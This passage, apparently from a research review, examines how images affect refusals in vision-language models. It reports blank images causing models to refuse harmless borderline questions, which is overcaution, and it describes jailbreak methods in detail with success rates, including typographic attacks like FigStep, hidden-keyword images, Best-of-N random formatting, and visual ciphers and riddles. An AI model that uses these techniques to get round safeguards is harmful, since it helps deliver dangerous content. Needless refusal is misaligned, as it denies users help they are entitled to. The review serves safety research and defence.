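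GPT-5 mini judged which replies were refusals, and it might misclassify a reply if an image changed its style. Gemini 2.5 Pro rescored the same replies and gave similar results, with increases of 57, 34 and 35 points. Compared with human labels for 100 replies from a related experiment, GPT-5 mini overcounted refusals by about 4 points more when there was an image, with an uncertainty range from −8 to +16. An error at the top of that range could not explain the results for Claude or GPT-4o mini, but it could account for much of the original 23-point increase for Flash-Lite.

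### Colour, size and the mention of an attachment

Extra caution about images might be reasonable if people who attach them ask for dangerous things more often, which the team could not measure. But this caution should not depend on which uninformative image someone attaches, and in some models it did.

In Flash-Lite, a black canvas produced 22 points more refusals than a white one of the same size. The outcome changed for 22 questions, always towards refusal. If colour made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all 22 going the same way would be

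$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{22}\approx 0.0000005$$

A white strip with an irrelevant caption about a mountain landscape raised refusals by 30 points in Flash-Lite and 28 in Claude compared with a blank strip of the same size. Attaching an image also raised refusals in GPT-4o mini, but the image's properties made little difference. The increases stayed within an 8-point range across three colours and several shapes, sizes and contents.

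Among the open models, Qwen3-VL-8B showed the largest effect. Its refusal rate on borderline questions started just above 50% and rose by 28 to 32 points in three separate runs. The team ran this model on its own server without a filter, so the effect does not require a provider's moderation system. Image size mattered for this model too, with a canvas 1,536 pixels wide producing a refusal rate 16 points higher than one 256 pixels wide.

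A larger canvas also uses more image tokens, 2,304 instead of 64, so the model may refuse more often because the input is longer. The team tested this by padding the questions with harmless filler text to match the canvases' token counts. With nothing added, the model refused 54% of the questions.

| Added tokens | Refusals with filler text | Refusals with a blank canvas |
|---|---|---|
| About 64 | 47% | 73% |
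| About 260 | 50% | 76% |
| About 2,310 | 54% | 86% |

The filler never raised refusals above the starting rate, so length alone does not explain the effect.

Telling the models to ignore the image helped only a little. In a system message, the team told each model that the image was a fixed placeholder and asked it to answer as if the image were not there. Claude's increase fell from 54 points to 42, GPT-4o mini's from 30 to 23 and Flash-Lite's from 23 to 17, though Flash-Lite's drop could be due to chance.

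The instruction backfired on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The canvas alone had no clear effect, but the canvas and the instruction together raised refusals from 15% to 47%. The team then removed the image and varied only the system message. The model refused 14% of the questions without a message and 24% with a bare instruction to respond to the text. Adding a statement that any attached file was a placeholder raised refusals to 40%, and changing "file" to "image" made no difference. Much of the increase in refusals therefore came from the placeholder statement, even though nothing was attached.

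For Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, attaching a canvas had a larger effect than mentioning an image in the system message. The model refused 51% of the questions as plain text, 59% when a system message mentioned an image, 81% with a canvas and no message, and 79% with both.

### The same canvas on harmful requests

A model that refuses more borderline questions should also refuse more harmful ones. The team tested this with OR-Bench's harmful requests, which its makers built in the same way as the borderline set. The canvas lowered the attack success rate from 18% to 0 for Claude, from 11% to 5% for Flash-Lite and from 6% to 1% for GPT-4o mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 14% to 13%. With 100 requests per model, the five-point drop for GPT-4o mini could be chance. (Some passages of the paper describe all four hosted models as becoming stricter, but its results show this for only three.)

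Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how many requests are harmful. If a share π of them is, the canvas does more good than harm only if one harmful answer is worse than one mistaken refusal by at least a factor of

$$k=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{increase in mistaken refusals}}{\text{decrease in harmful answers}}$$

For Claude, the increase was 51 points and the decrease was 18. If 1% of requests are harmful, k is 99 × 51/18, or about 280. At 10%, it is about 26. This calculation applies the borderline refusal rate to every harmless request, even though the rate for neutral requests hardly changed. π is better read as the harmful share of sensitive-sounding requests, which is presumably higher than the harmful share of all requests.

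For two open models, by contrast, the attack success rate rose with the blank canvas. It went from 48% to 81% for Pixtral-12B, made by the French company Mistral, and from 37% to 76% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. For LLaVA, 39 requests changed from a safe outcome to a harmful one, and none changed from harmful to safe.

Some of this change may be in tone. In one example, the model answered a text-only request about phishing but began with a legal and ethical warning. With the canvas attached, it went straight into a guide. A judge may be more lenient towards an answer that opens with a warning, in which case dropping the warning would raise the success rate even if the model would have answered either way.

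### Recognising a harmful request and answering it anyway

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, investigated how an image weakens refusal inside a model. They first report a result similar to the one above, in which adding a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate by 28 points on HADES, a collection of harmful requests with matching images. Their main experiments use images related to the request (generated scenes, pictures of harmful keywords or the two combined), so those experiments are only indirect evidence about blank images.

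Zou and colleagues argued that an image stops a model from perceiving the danger in a request. Wei and colleagues object that they based this conclusion on requests whose harmful part had been moved from the text into the picture. A model might answer such a request because the remaining text is harmless, or because pictures convey abstract ideas like fraud poorly. To rule out these explanations, Wei and colleagues kept the text openly harmful.

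Wei and colleagues then compared the model's activations on harmless requests, harmful requests it refused, and harmful requests it answered. Simple classifiers separated the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and later layers. If the model had represented the answered harmful requests as harmless, those two groups should have been hard to tell apart. They conclude that the model detects the harm but fails to refuse.

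The evidence for recognition is suggestive but not conclusive. The harmless requests came from a general training set for LLaVA, so a classifier could separate them from the harmful ones by subject matter alone. Wei and colleagues also point out that many harmful answers contained safety warnings, but they counted these with a keyword list that includes phrases like "it is essential to". In their example of a harmful answer, that phrase introduces both a harmful step and a real warning.

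To measure the effect of an image, they start with a jailbreak direction, which runs from the average activation for refused harmful requests to the average for answered ones:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{answered}}-\mu_{\text{refused}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{answered}}-\mu_{\text{refused}}\rVert}$$

The refusal direction r compares harmful requests with harmless ones, whereas both groups here are harmful. The jailbreak-related shift s is how far adding the image moves a request along d:

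$$s=(h_{\text{text and image}}-h_{\text{text}})\cdot d$$

where h is the activation at the last input token of one layer.

For example, suppose the refused requests average (2, 6) and the answered ones average (5, 2). The difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so the jailbreak direction d is (0.6, −0.8). If an image moves a request from (2, 6) to (6, 7), the movement is (4, 1), and its component along d is 4 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.6. Dividing by the length of the movement, about 4.1, gives a normalised shift of 0.39. The rest of the movement is perpendicular to d and may just encode what the picture shows.

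The normalised shift was typically above 0.3 for harmful requests that the models answered and below 0.1 for harmless ones. In tests on LLaVA-1.5, Wei and colleagues mixed noise into the generated scenes and found that clearer scenes produced larger shifts and more harmful answers. Pictures that matched the request more closely had the same effect.

### Removing the shift

The defence, called JRS-Rem, processes each request with and without its image. If the normalised shift at a layer exceeds 0.2, the defence subtracts s times d from the activation before the model writes its first token. In the example, the request moves from (6, 7) to about (5.0, 8.3). This removes the image's shift along d but keeps the rest of its effect. Wei and colleagues estimated each model's direction from 50 answered and 50 refused HADES requests, which they left out of the tests.

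The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after the defence, for images that combined a generated scene with harmful keywords. RedTeam2K is another collection of harmful requests.

| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9 → 12.4 | 81.4 → 11.7 | 49.8 → 21.9 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7 → 2.1 | 73.1 → 5.1 | 39.2 → 9.1 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7 → 6.1 | 73.1 → 5.7 | 43.6 → 9.6 |
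| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.9 → 2.8 | 20.6 → 3.7 | 20.5 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1 → 2.0 | 17.4 → 4.3 | 13.8 → 2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4 → 0.9 | 6.0 → 2.9 | 7.0 → 3.1 |

The defence worked on all six models, though the newest had little room for improvement. The defence was less effective when the harmful purpose appeared only in the picture, where it cut LLaVA-1.5's rate on HADES from 67% to 35%.

Other tests support a causal role for the direction. Subtracting an equally large component along a random direction left LLaVA's HADES rate at 84%. When Wei and colleagues added a typical jailbreak shift to harmful requests that LLaVA had refused, it answered about 80% of them, compared with at most 1.6% when the shift was in a random direction.

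However, these tests do not show that the image causes the jailbreak only through its effect on this direction. Pushing a request back along the direction, from compliance towards refusal, might restore refusal no matter what had weakened it. The main comparisons also omit the success rate for the same requests without an image, which would show whether the defence restores the model's ordinary refusal behaviour or makes it stricter.

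The defence lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks only slightly. LLaVA-1.5 lost half a point on one and nothing on the other two, while Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.5 points on a science test. But none of these benchmarks consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous, where over-refusal would show up. The defence corrects only shifts towards answering, so it would not undo the extra refusals that a blank canvas causes in Qwen3-VL-8B.

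An attacker who knows about the defence might try to avoid triggering it. Wei and colleagues optimised an image patch against the defended LLaVA-1.5 with full access to the model and the rule. The patch succeeded on at most 14 of 100 requests, compared with 12 for a patch made without knowledge of the defence. The defence needs access to the model's activations, so customers of a hosted service can't add it themselves, and it doesn't protect against text-only jailbreaks.

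### Blank, harmful and written images on ten models

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* makes a broader comparison, testing ten open models on the same 472 harmful requests with no image and with seven kinds of image. The text prompt always contained the full request. The table below shows refusal rates, in percent, for four of these conditions. In the last column, the image shows the request as written words, as in a typographic attack.

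| Model | No image | Blank | Harmful image | Written request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 76.9 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 96.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 81.8 |
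| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 87.4 | 87.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 67.8 |

On average, the ten models refused 92.6% of openly harmful text requests without an image and 92.5% with a blank one. Individual models changed more with the blank image, from a 10-point rise in refusal for Qwen3-VL-2B to a 7-point fall for GLM-4.1V. Average refusal was 90.9% with harmful images and 89.4% with images of written requests, so the content of the image made a small difference overall. But for InternVL3.5-8B, refusal fell by about 10 points with an image of a written request and by only 1 point with a blank image.

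The team kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, which limits what these figures can show. Refusal rates had little room to rise with an image, and the selection makes text-only refusal look higher by comparison, because the team did not screen requests the same way with an image attached.

The pattern was different for unrelated harmless questions. With a blank image, nine of the ten models refused about 5% or fewer, and Qwen3-VL-2B refused 15%. Harmful images raised the rates to between 3.5% and 42%, and written harmful requests raised them to between 11% and 60%. Gemma-4-31B refused 19% of harmless questions with a random everyday photograph and 17% with a harmful image, so its extra refusals can't all be a response to visible danger.

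This agrees with the blank-canvas study where the two overlap. In both, a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of ordinary requests from about 2% to about 5%, but made little difference on openly harmful requests, which the model already refused almost every time.

The team also searched the models for individual neurons that control refusal. It found 48 to 130 per model using harmful text, and zero to nine using harmful images with neutral text. Switching off the text neurons reduced refusal of openly harmful requests by an average of 43 points across the image conditions, while switching off the image neurons changed it by about one point. The comparison is uneven because there were far more text neurons (105 versus one in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example). Still, it suggests that these models' refusals depend mainly on the text, even when there is an image.

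### Possible reasons for the opposite results

The type of request can't by itself explain why an unrelated image has different effects. On the harmful requests in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, the same canvas reduced Claude's attack success rate to zero and doubled LLaVA-1.5's. The type of request may still explain part of the difference, since the rise in refusals is largest on harmless borderline questions and Wei and colleagues studied harmful ones.

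Within one model, the effect of the canvas may still depend on how the request is worded. The team gave Qwen3-VL-8B 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, first in plain words and then disguised as set theory, formal logic or code. Attaching the canvas lowered the success rate from 17% to 7% for the plain requests and from 52% to 40% for set theory. The drop from 51% to 46% for logic could easily be chance. For code, the rate rose from 63% to 73%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

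The team compared three Qwen releases to test whether a model's age matters. On borderline questions, the canvas raised refusals by 8 points in Qwen2-VL-7B, 1 point in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 28 points in Qwen3-VL-8B. The newest model had the largest increase, but Qwen2-VL already refused 72% without an image, so its rate had less room to rise. Each release also changed the vision encoder, training data and safety training together. Outside this family, age predicts the effect poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite belong to the same generation but reacted differently, and Qwen2-VL is about as old as Pixtral but did not answer harmful requests more often with the canvas.

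Safety training is a more promising explanation, though the evidence is thin. Pixtral and LLaVA-1.5, the two models that became less safe, answered 48% and 37% of the harmful requests without an image. The other eight models with comparable figures answered at most 18%, and none became clearly less safe. Their low rates could not fall far but could have risen a lot, so the pattern is not just a limit of the scale. It would fit the idea that an image weakens refusal in models with weak safety training and strengthens it in models with stronger training.

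The team's classification of models by safety training did not predict the increase in borderline refusals. Four of five open models had the same rating, yet their increases ranged from 0 to 32 points. The scan included no open model with strong safety training, because the only candidate would not run on the team's software. A better test, which none of the three studies ran, would compare copies of one model given different amounts of safety training, with the same canvas attached to each copy's requests.

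Qwen3-VL-8B would be a good model for connecting the two lines of research. Its weights are public, a blank canvas makes it refuse more, and Wei and colleagues have already estimated its jailbreak direction. If the same direction causes both effects, a blank canvas should shift borderline questions negatively along it. The papers don't report that measurement.

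## Writing the request inside the image

In a typographic attack, the image contains the harmful part of the request as written words. The typed text can then be harmless, such as an instruction to do what the picture describes. The model can read the words because its developers trained it to recognise text in documents, signs and screenshots. But it may refuse a request in an image less reliably than a typed one, because it learned refusal mainly from typed requests.

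### The first typographic attacks

Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) introduced *FigStep*, which turns each harmful question into the heading of a numbered list with empty entries. The list is drawn as black text on a white square and sent with a typed, harmless-looking request to fill it in. Their test set, SafeBench, has 500 questions written by GPT-4, 50 on each of ten topics, including malware and financial advice. The team judged the answers by hand and counted a success if any of five attempts worked. On six open models, the average attack success rate was 44.8% for the typed questions and 82.5% for FigStep.

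The increase varied widely around the average. The rate rose from 23.8% to 82.6% for a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2, but only from 83.4% to 85.2% for one built on the less cautious Vicuna 13B. The largest rise, from 8.2% to 87.0%, was for CogVLM, an open Chinese model. Its starting rate was low because it handled text-only questions badly, not because it was cautious. It often replied that the image did not mention the subject, even though there was no image.

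FigStep changes the wording of a request as well as drawing it, so Gong and colleagues tested the parts separately on 50 questions. These are the success rates in percent:

| Version of the request | LLaVA-1.5-13B | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question typed | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| List and instruction both typed | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Question drawn, with a typed request to answer it | 0 | 26 | 4 |
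| List drawn, nothing typed | 4 | 34 | 0 |
| List drawn, instruction typed (FigStep) | 92 | 90 | 82 |

Putting the plain question in an image did little to help the attacker, and on LLaVA it eliminated every success. The unfinished list helped somewhat when typed, and putting it in an image raised the success rate by another 32 points on LLaVA and 60 on MiniGPT-4. So the attack depends on combining a task that invites completion with an image that contains the harmful words.

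The team also compared the models' final-layer activations for harmful and harmless questions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two groups of activations were far apart when the questions were typed but overlapped when they were drawn as images. The shared list format cannot explain the overlap, because the groups stayed apart when the team typed the same list. But the comparison used a two-dimensional projection, which can hide differences in the full vectors.

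FigStep's success rate was 34% on GPT-4V and 48% on GPT-4o, both hosted models, compared with 18% and 28% for typed questions. OpenAI had said it ran a text-recognition filter on images sent to GPT-4V. Splitting the harmful phrase across three images, so that none contained a readable harmful word, raised the success rate to 70% on GPT-4V and 62% on GPT-4o.

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) moved only the key phrase of each request into an image. The image showed the phrase as written words, a generated picture of the thing it names, or both, and the typed question referred to the image instead. The benchmark has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, with three images per question, for a total of 5,040 pairs. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 41.0% of the typed questions alone, 45.4% with the generated picture, 71.5% with the written phrase and 72.1% with both. Nearly all of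 the increase came from the written words.

The often-quoted rise from 5% to 77% comes from only one scenario, illegal activity, with words and picture combined. The overall average is also misleading, because five of the scenarios concern politics, government decisions, or legal, financial and health advice, where the model already failed most of the time. The published figures rise on average from 88% to 98% for those five scenarios and from 11% to 55% for the eight openly harmful ones.

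HADES, the source of the harmful requests that Wei and colleagues used, is also the name of a three-stage attack. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, wrote 750 harmful instructions in five categories, each containing one harmful keyword. In the first stage, they draw the keyword and replace it in the typed text with a reference to the picture. They then add a generated harmful scene, refined over five rounds, and finally an optimised image. The widely cited success rate of 90% on LLaVA-1.5 is for all three stages together, so it does not measure the typographic attack alone. The results by stage, in percent, were:

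| Input | LLaVA-1.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request, no image | 26.1 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Typed request, blank image | 54.1 | 23.3 | 3.9 |
| Typed request, keyword also drawn | 65.6 | 34.4 | 1.7 |
| Keyword only in the image | 58.1 | 51.3 | 3.2 |
| Plus generated scene | 78.5 | 71.6 | 15.1 |
| Plus optimised image | 90.3 | not tested | not tested |

Moving the keyword into the image was only slightly more effective against LLaVA-1.5 than attaching a blank image, even though the open models had up to five attempts to read the word. Against Gemini, its success rate was 28 points higher than with a blank image. It almost never worked against GPT-4V.

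On LLaVA-1.5, removing the keyword from the typed text lowered success by more than seven points. Li and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes misread the drawn word and answered a harmless question instead. They also suggest that its language model had so little safety training that there was not much to bypass.

### The same words, typed and drawn

These early attacks changed the wording and the medium together. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, kept the words the same. They sent 1,000 prompts to four models, first as typed text and then as black text on a white square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with a short typed instruction to follow the image. They repeated the image test at twelve font sizes. These are the success rates in percent for the typed prompts and six of the sizes:

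| Version | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |
| Drawn, 28 pixels | 5.7 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 46.0 |
| Drawn, 20 pixels | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| Drawn, 12 pixels | 7.0 | 18.8 | 75.5 | 42.7 |
| Drawn, 10 pixels | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| Drawn, 8 pixels | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| Drawn, 6 pixels | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |

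At the most effective font size for each model, writing the prompt inside the image reduced the attack's success rate from 36% to 8% on GPT-4o and from 47% to 22% on Claude. Qwen3-VL-4B answered about as often either way. Mistral's rate fell from 85.0% to 75.5%. Balakrishnan and colleagues also call these rates comparable, but with 1,000 prompts the drop is too large to be chance.

The two studies used very different typed prompts, which may help explain why this result looks like the opposite of FigStep's. Gong and colleagues' baseline was a plain question. Balakrishnan and colleagues took their prompts from a collection in which every request already contained a text jailbreak, so the typed versions were strong attacks. About a quarter used GCG, a method that uses a model's gradients to search for a string of characters to append to the request. On GPT-4o, these GCG prompts succeeded 76.4%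 of the time when typed and 4.9% when drawn, accounting for more than half of that model's overall drop.

A GCG string is tuned to a model's text tokens, so it could easily lose its effect when drawn as an image. This can't fully explain the drop, because Claude's rate also fell by about half, from 42.8% to 21.0%, on ordinary jailbreak prompts. Qwen3-VL-4B answered the GCG prompts just as often in either form, although it might have answered many of those requests without the added string. The results show that drawing an existing text jailbreak as an image can weaken it. Because the study did not test the plain requests, it doesn't show whether drawing would help or hurt an attacker who starts with an ordinary harmful question.

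The team accessed the three hosted models with the provider's guardrails switched off, so most refusals came from the models themselves. Its judge counted an attack as successful if the answer contained any useful information, even alongside warnings. This lenient standard makes the absolute success rates hard to compare with those of other studies, but it matters less for comparing typed and drawn versions of the same prompt.

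### Legible enough to read, but not refused

A typographic attack succeeds only if the model reads the words and then complies. If a misread request never produces a harmful answer, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reads})\times P(\text{complies}\mid\text{reads})$$

The two conditions can conflict, because large, clear type makes the request easier to understand but may also make it easier for the model to recognise as harmful. Faint or tiny type may avoid refusal only because the model can't read the request. Suppose a model reads 95% of clear images and complies with 20% of the requests it reads, giving a success rate of 19%. If blurring the text means the model can read only 30% of the images, it would have to comply with more than 63% of the requests it reads for the success rate to rise.

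Font size affected success mainly below 10 pixels. Mistral's rate rose from 15.0% at 6 pixels to 67.9% at 8, and all four models were close to their highest rates by 10 or 12. Smaller text probably works less well because one image token has to represent too many letters. In Qwen2.5-VL, for example, each image token covers 28 by 28 pixels, which would hold parts of about four lines of 6-pixel text.

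If there were a size at which models could read the words but failed to refuse the request, success should peak there and fall as the type grew. Claude shows a slight peak, with 21.6% at 10 pixels and between 16.4% and 18.8% at every larger size. This is weak evidence for such a size, because it is the highest of twelve results and repeated runs varied. When the team tested unaltered 20-pixel images twice, Qwen3-VL-4B's rate was 48.2% in one run and 43.4% in the other.

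The second run was the baseline for tests of altered images, all with 20-pixel text:

| Change to the image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
| Random noise | 5.1 | 16.6 | 74.4 | 41.8 |
| Low contrast | 7.6 | 14.9 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Grey background | 8.1 | 17.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 |
| Inverted colours | 5.4 | 17.4 | 74.0 | 43.5 |
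| Moderate blur | 5.5 | 14.9 | 73.5 | 38.3 |
| Rotated 30° | 6.1 | 8.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| Rotated 90° | 4.8 | 9.2 | 39.9 | 18.2 |
| Blur, noise and low contrast together | 3.0 | 3.2 | 44.6 | 28.7 |
| Heavy blur | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |

None of these changes clearly helped the attacker. Mild changes made little difference, and heavy blur reduced success on every model. Rotation roughly halved the attack success rates for Mistral, Qwen3-VL-4B and Claude, although the paper's discussion describes Claude as relatively stable. GPT-4o's rate was already so low that an effect of rotation would be hard to see.

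Gong and colleagues found similar differences between models when they varied the lettering. As scored by a judge model, FigStep's success rate on MiniGPT-4 fell from 72% to 46% with random fonts and colours, and to 22% with handwriting. On LLaVA it fell only from 72% to 68% with random fonts and colours, and to 64% with handwriting. Strong noise hardly affected any of their three models, perhaps because the letters were 80 pixels high.

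A low attack success rate can mean that a model refuses a request in an image or that it misreads it, so Liu and colleagues counted refusals separately. Some of the twelve models they tested looked safe because they misread the image or described it instead of answering. IDEFICS, for instance, had a low attack success rate because it often wrote something irrelevant. None of the models had both a low success rate and a high refusal rate.

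A model can also grasp some of a text's meaning without transcribing it. *Seeing the Threat* (2025) found that LLaVA could not copy out the words in typographic images, yet its image tokens were close to words with related meanings. Llama 3.2 Vision had also encoded some of the meaning, but it refused to read out the text, saying it could not identify people, even when the image contained no personal information. Asking a model to transcribe the image is therefore an imperfect but useful test of whether it understood the request. Balakrishnan and colleagues report no such test, so poor reading probably explains their results at small sizes, but this is unproven.

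### What embedding distance predicts

Balakrishnan and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict which images succeed. They used two embedding models, JinaCLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which convert both text and images into vectors in a shared space. For each prompt, they measured the distance between the vector for the typed words and the vector for the image of those words:

$$d=\left\lVert\frac{v_{\text{image}}}{\lVert v_{\text{image}}\rVert}-\frac{v_{\text{text}}}{\lVert v_{\text{text}}\rVert}\right\rVert$$

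Both vectors have length 1 after the division, so d depends only on the angle between them, and the cosine similarity is 1 − d²/2. With JinaCLIP, the average distance between the image and the typed text fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28, which corresponds to a rise in cosine similarity from 0.20 to 0.41.

Across the twelve font sizes, a smaller distance went with a higher success rate. The correlation r ranged from −0.71 to −0.80 with JinaCLIP and from −0.81 to −0.93 with Qwen3-VL-Embedding, depending on the target model. The team suggests that an image succeeds more often when the model represents it similarly to the typed text.

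These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each is calculated from only twelve pairs of averages, one pair per font size, so it doesn't show which individual prompts succeed. Font size also affects both measurements. Larger letters are easier for the embedding model to match to the text and easier for the target model to read, so the measurements would be correlated even if neither influenced the other.

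The result also depends heavily on the two smallest sizes, 6 and 8 pixels. Recalculating without them from the published JinaCLIP averages gives correlations of about +0.2 for GPT-4o, +0.8 for Claude, −0.1 for Mistral and −0.6 for Qwen3-VL-4B. With Qwen3-VL-Embedding, the negative correlation also disappears for GPT-4o and Claude. Ten averages are too few to establish a positive relationship for Claude, but they give no sign that distance predicts success on GPT-4o or Claude once the text is legible.

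Comparing kinds of prompt at the same font size also gives reason to doubt that images closer to their text are more likely to succeed. Images of prompts from GPTFuzz, an automated jailbreak method, were the closest to their text, at a JinaCLIP distance of 1.07, but none worked on GPT-4o. Images of prompts from another method, TAP, were further away at 1.12 but succeeded 38.4% of the time. The refusal condition probably explains this, since a model may read both images well but refuse only one.

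The altered images gave correlations from −0.72 to −0.89 with JinaCLIP and from −0.63 to −0.99 with Qwen3-VL-Embedding. The weakest correlation, for GPT-4o, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Adding noise brought the image slightly closer to the text than leaving it unchanged, but did not raise success on any model. A causal test would change an image's embedding distance while keeping its legibility constant, ideally using the target model's own image tokens, then check whether compliance changes.

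### Random formatting and repeated attempts

One format may fail where another works, and an attacker can simply keep trying. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, drew 159 HarmBench requests in random fonts, colours, sizes and positions over a background of coloured blocks. They sent up to 7,200 versions of each request until the model gave a harmful answer, and reviewed the apparent successes by hand. The success rates were:

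| Model | Requests answered within 7,200 image attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% |

Repeated changes to typed requests worked better on every model. On GPT-4o, they reached 87% in the same number of attempts.

To find out how much of the attack's success came from repetition alone, Hughes and colleagues sent a plain image of each request, with white text on black, 500 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave a harmful answer to these plain images. Varying the image produced more successes than repeating it on all the models they tested, so the formatting contributed. They also ran the attack with the randomness of the models' answers at its lowest setting, where repeating an identical input achieves little. Varied images still worked, though somewhat less often.

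Varying an image's format over many attempts can produce a jailbreak even when nearly every format fails. If a plain image never succeeds but one random format in 1,000 has a 25% chance of success, the average chance per randomly formatted image is 0.025%. An attacker who tries 500 such images, each with a new random format, has about a 12% chance of at least one success, and after 7,200 the chance is about 83%.

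When Hughes and colleagues sent successful images again, the images worked only about 25% of the time on average. That is far above the success rate of a typical random image, although some of the difference must come from requests that were easy to begin with. The 25% rate also means that the search did not usually find a dependable format.

The success rate after N attempts roughly followed

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b}$$

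where a and b are constants fitted to each model. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, the team predicted the image results at 7,200 with an average error of 6.3 percentage points. The curve has no ceiling below 100%, so a figure such as 56% for GPT-4o describes a particular number of attempts and would probably rise with more.

### Where the words stand in the picture

The Best-of-N results don't show whether the position of the words matters, because position changed together with font, colour and size. In a later experiment, Hughes and colleagues kept the position, size and thickness of the text fixed and added an optimised piece of text before each request. The attack's success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 32% to 70%. A high success rate evidently doesn't require varying the position, but we can't estimate how much position contributes because the added text also changed the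 requests.

A literature search found no study that moved the same words around an otherwise unchanged image and measured refusal. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) comes closest, splitting a request into three parts and placing them among other pictures in a grid of twelve. Changing the shape of the grid had little effect on success. However, the typed instruction specified which pictures to read, so the model did not have to find the harmful words itself. A direct test would also need to check how well the model reads text in each position, since a drop in success near the edge could come from poor reading instead of refusal.

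## Hiding the request in symbols, scenes and crowded layouts

A typographic attack writes the harmful words legibly in the image. Other attacks omit those words or split them up, so the request can't be read from any single part of the input and the model has to decode or assemble it. This may bypass refusals triggered by particular words, but the model can also fail to work out the request.

### Four puzzles, with and without pictures

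*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, presented at ICML 2026, tested four attacks of this kind on six models, using 159 requests from HarmBench.

The visual cipher replaces every word of the request with a symbol, and a second image holds a legend that matches symbols to words. The other three attacks replace up to four revealing words in the typed request with placeholders, so the sentence looks harmless, and use pictures to supply the missing meanings. Object replacement puts a harmless object, such as a banana, in place of a dangerous one in a scene that still suggests the original. Word replacement does the same to lettering in a picture, such as the title on a book cover. In a picture riddle, the missing concept is the answer to a visual analogy with harmless parts.

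Each attack has a text-only counterpart. The text cipher uses nonsense words and a typed legend but keeps the same request and instructions, so it isolates the effect of the medium fairly well. The comparison is less controlled for the two replacement attacks, which share one text version, a set of sentences in which a harmless word replaces the harmful one. The intended meaning may be easier or harder to infer from a sentence than from a scene. The picture riddles are compared with written analogies.

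Three judge models sorted each answer into refusal, misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. The majority label counted, and ties went to the label least favourable to the attacker. Most of the results use best-of-five scoring, but a riddle attack succeeded if any combination of the candidate riddles worked. With three candidates for each of up to four concepts, that could mean as many as 81 tries, so the riddle results aren't comparable with the others. These are the success rates in percent, for text and then for pictures:

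| Model | Cipher | Objects | Words | Riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 → 40.9 | 8.1 → 4.1 | 8.1 → 12.9 | 39.6 → 13.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 → 97.5 | 58.8 → 52.0 | 58.8 → 32.8 | 67.9 → 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 → 14.5 | 19.0 → 45.6 | 19.0 → 48.6 | no text result; 6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 → 8.2 | 16.9 → 11.5 | 16.9 → 14.4 | 24.5 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 → 87.4 | 39.0 → 41.1 | 39.0 → 58.1 | 62.3 → 38.4 |
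| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 → 86.2 | 29.5 → 35.6 | 29.5 → 51.5 | 51.6 → 29.6 |

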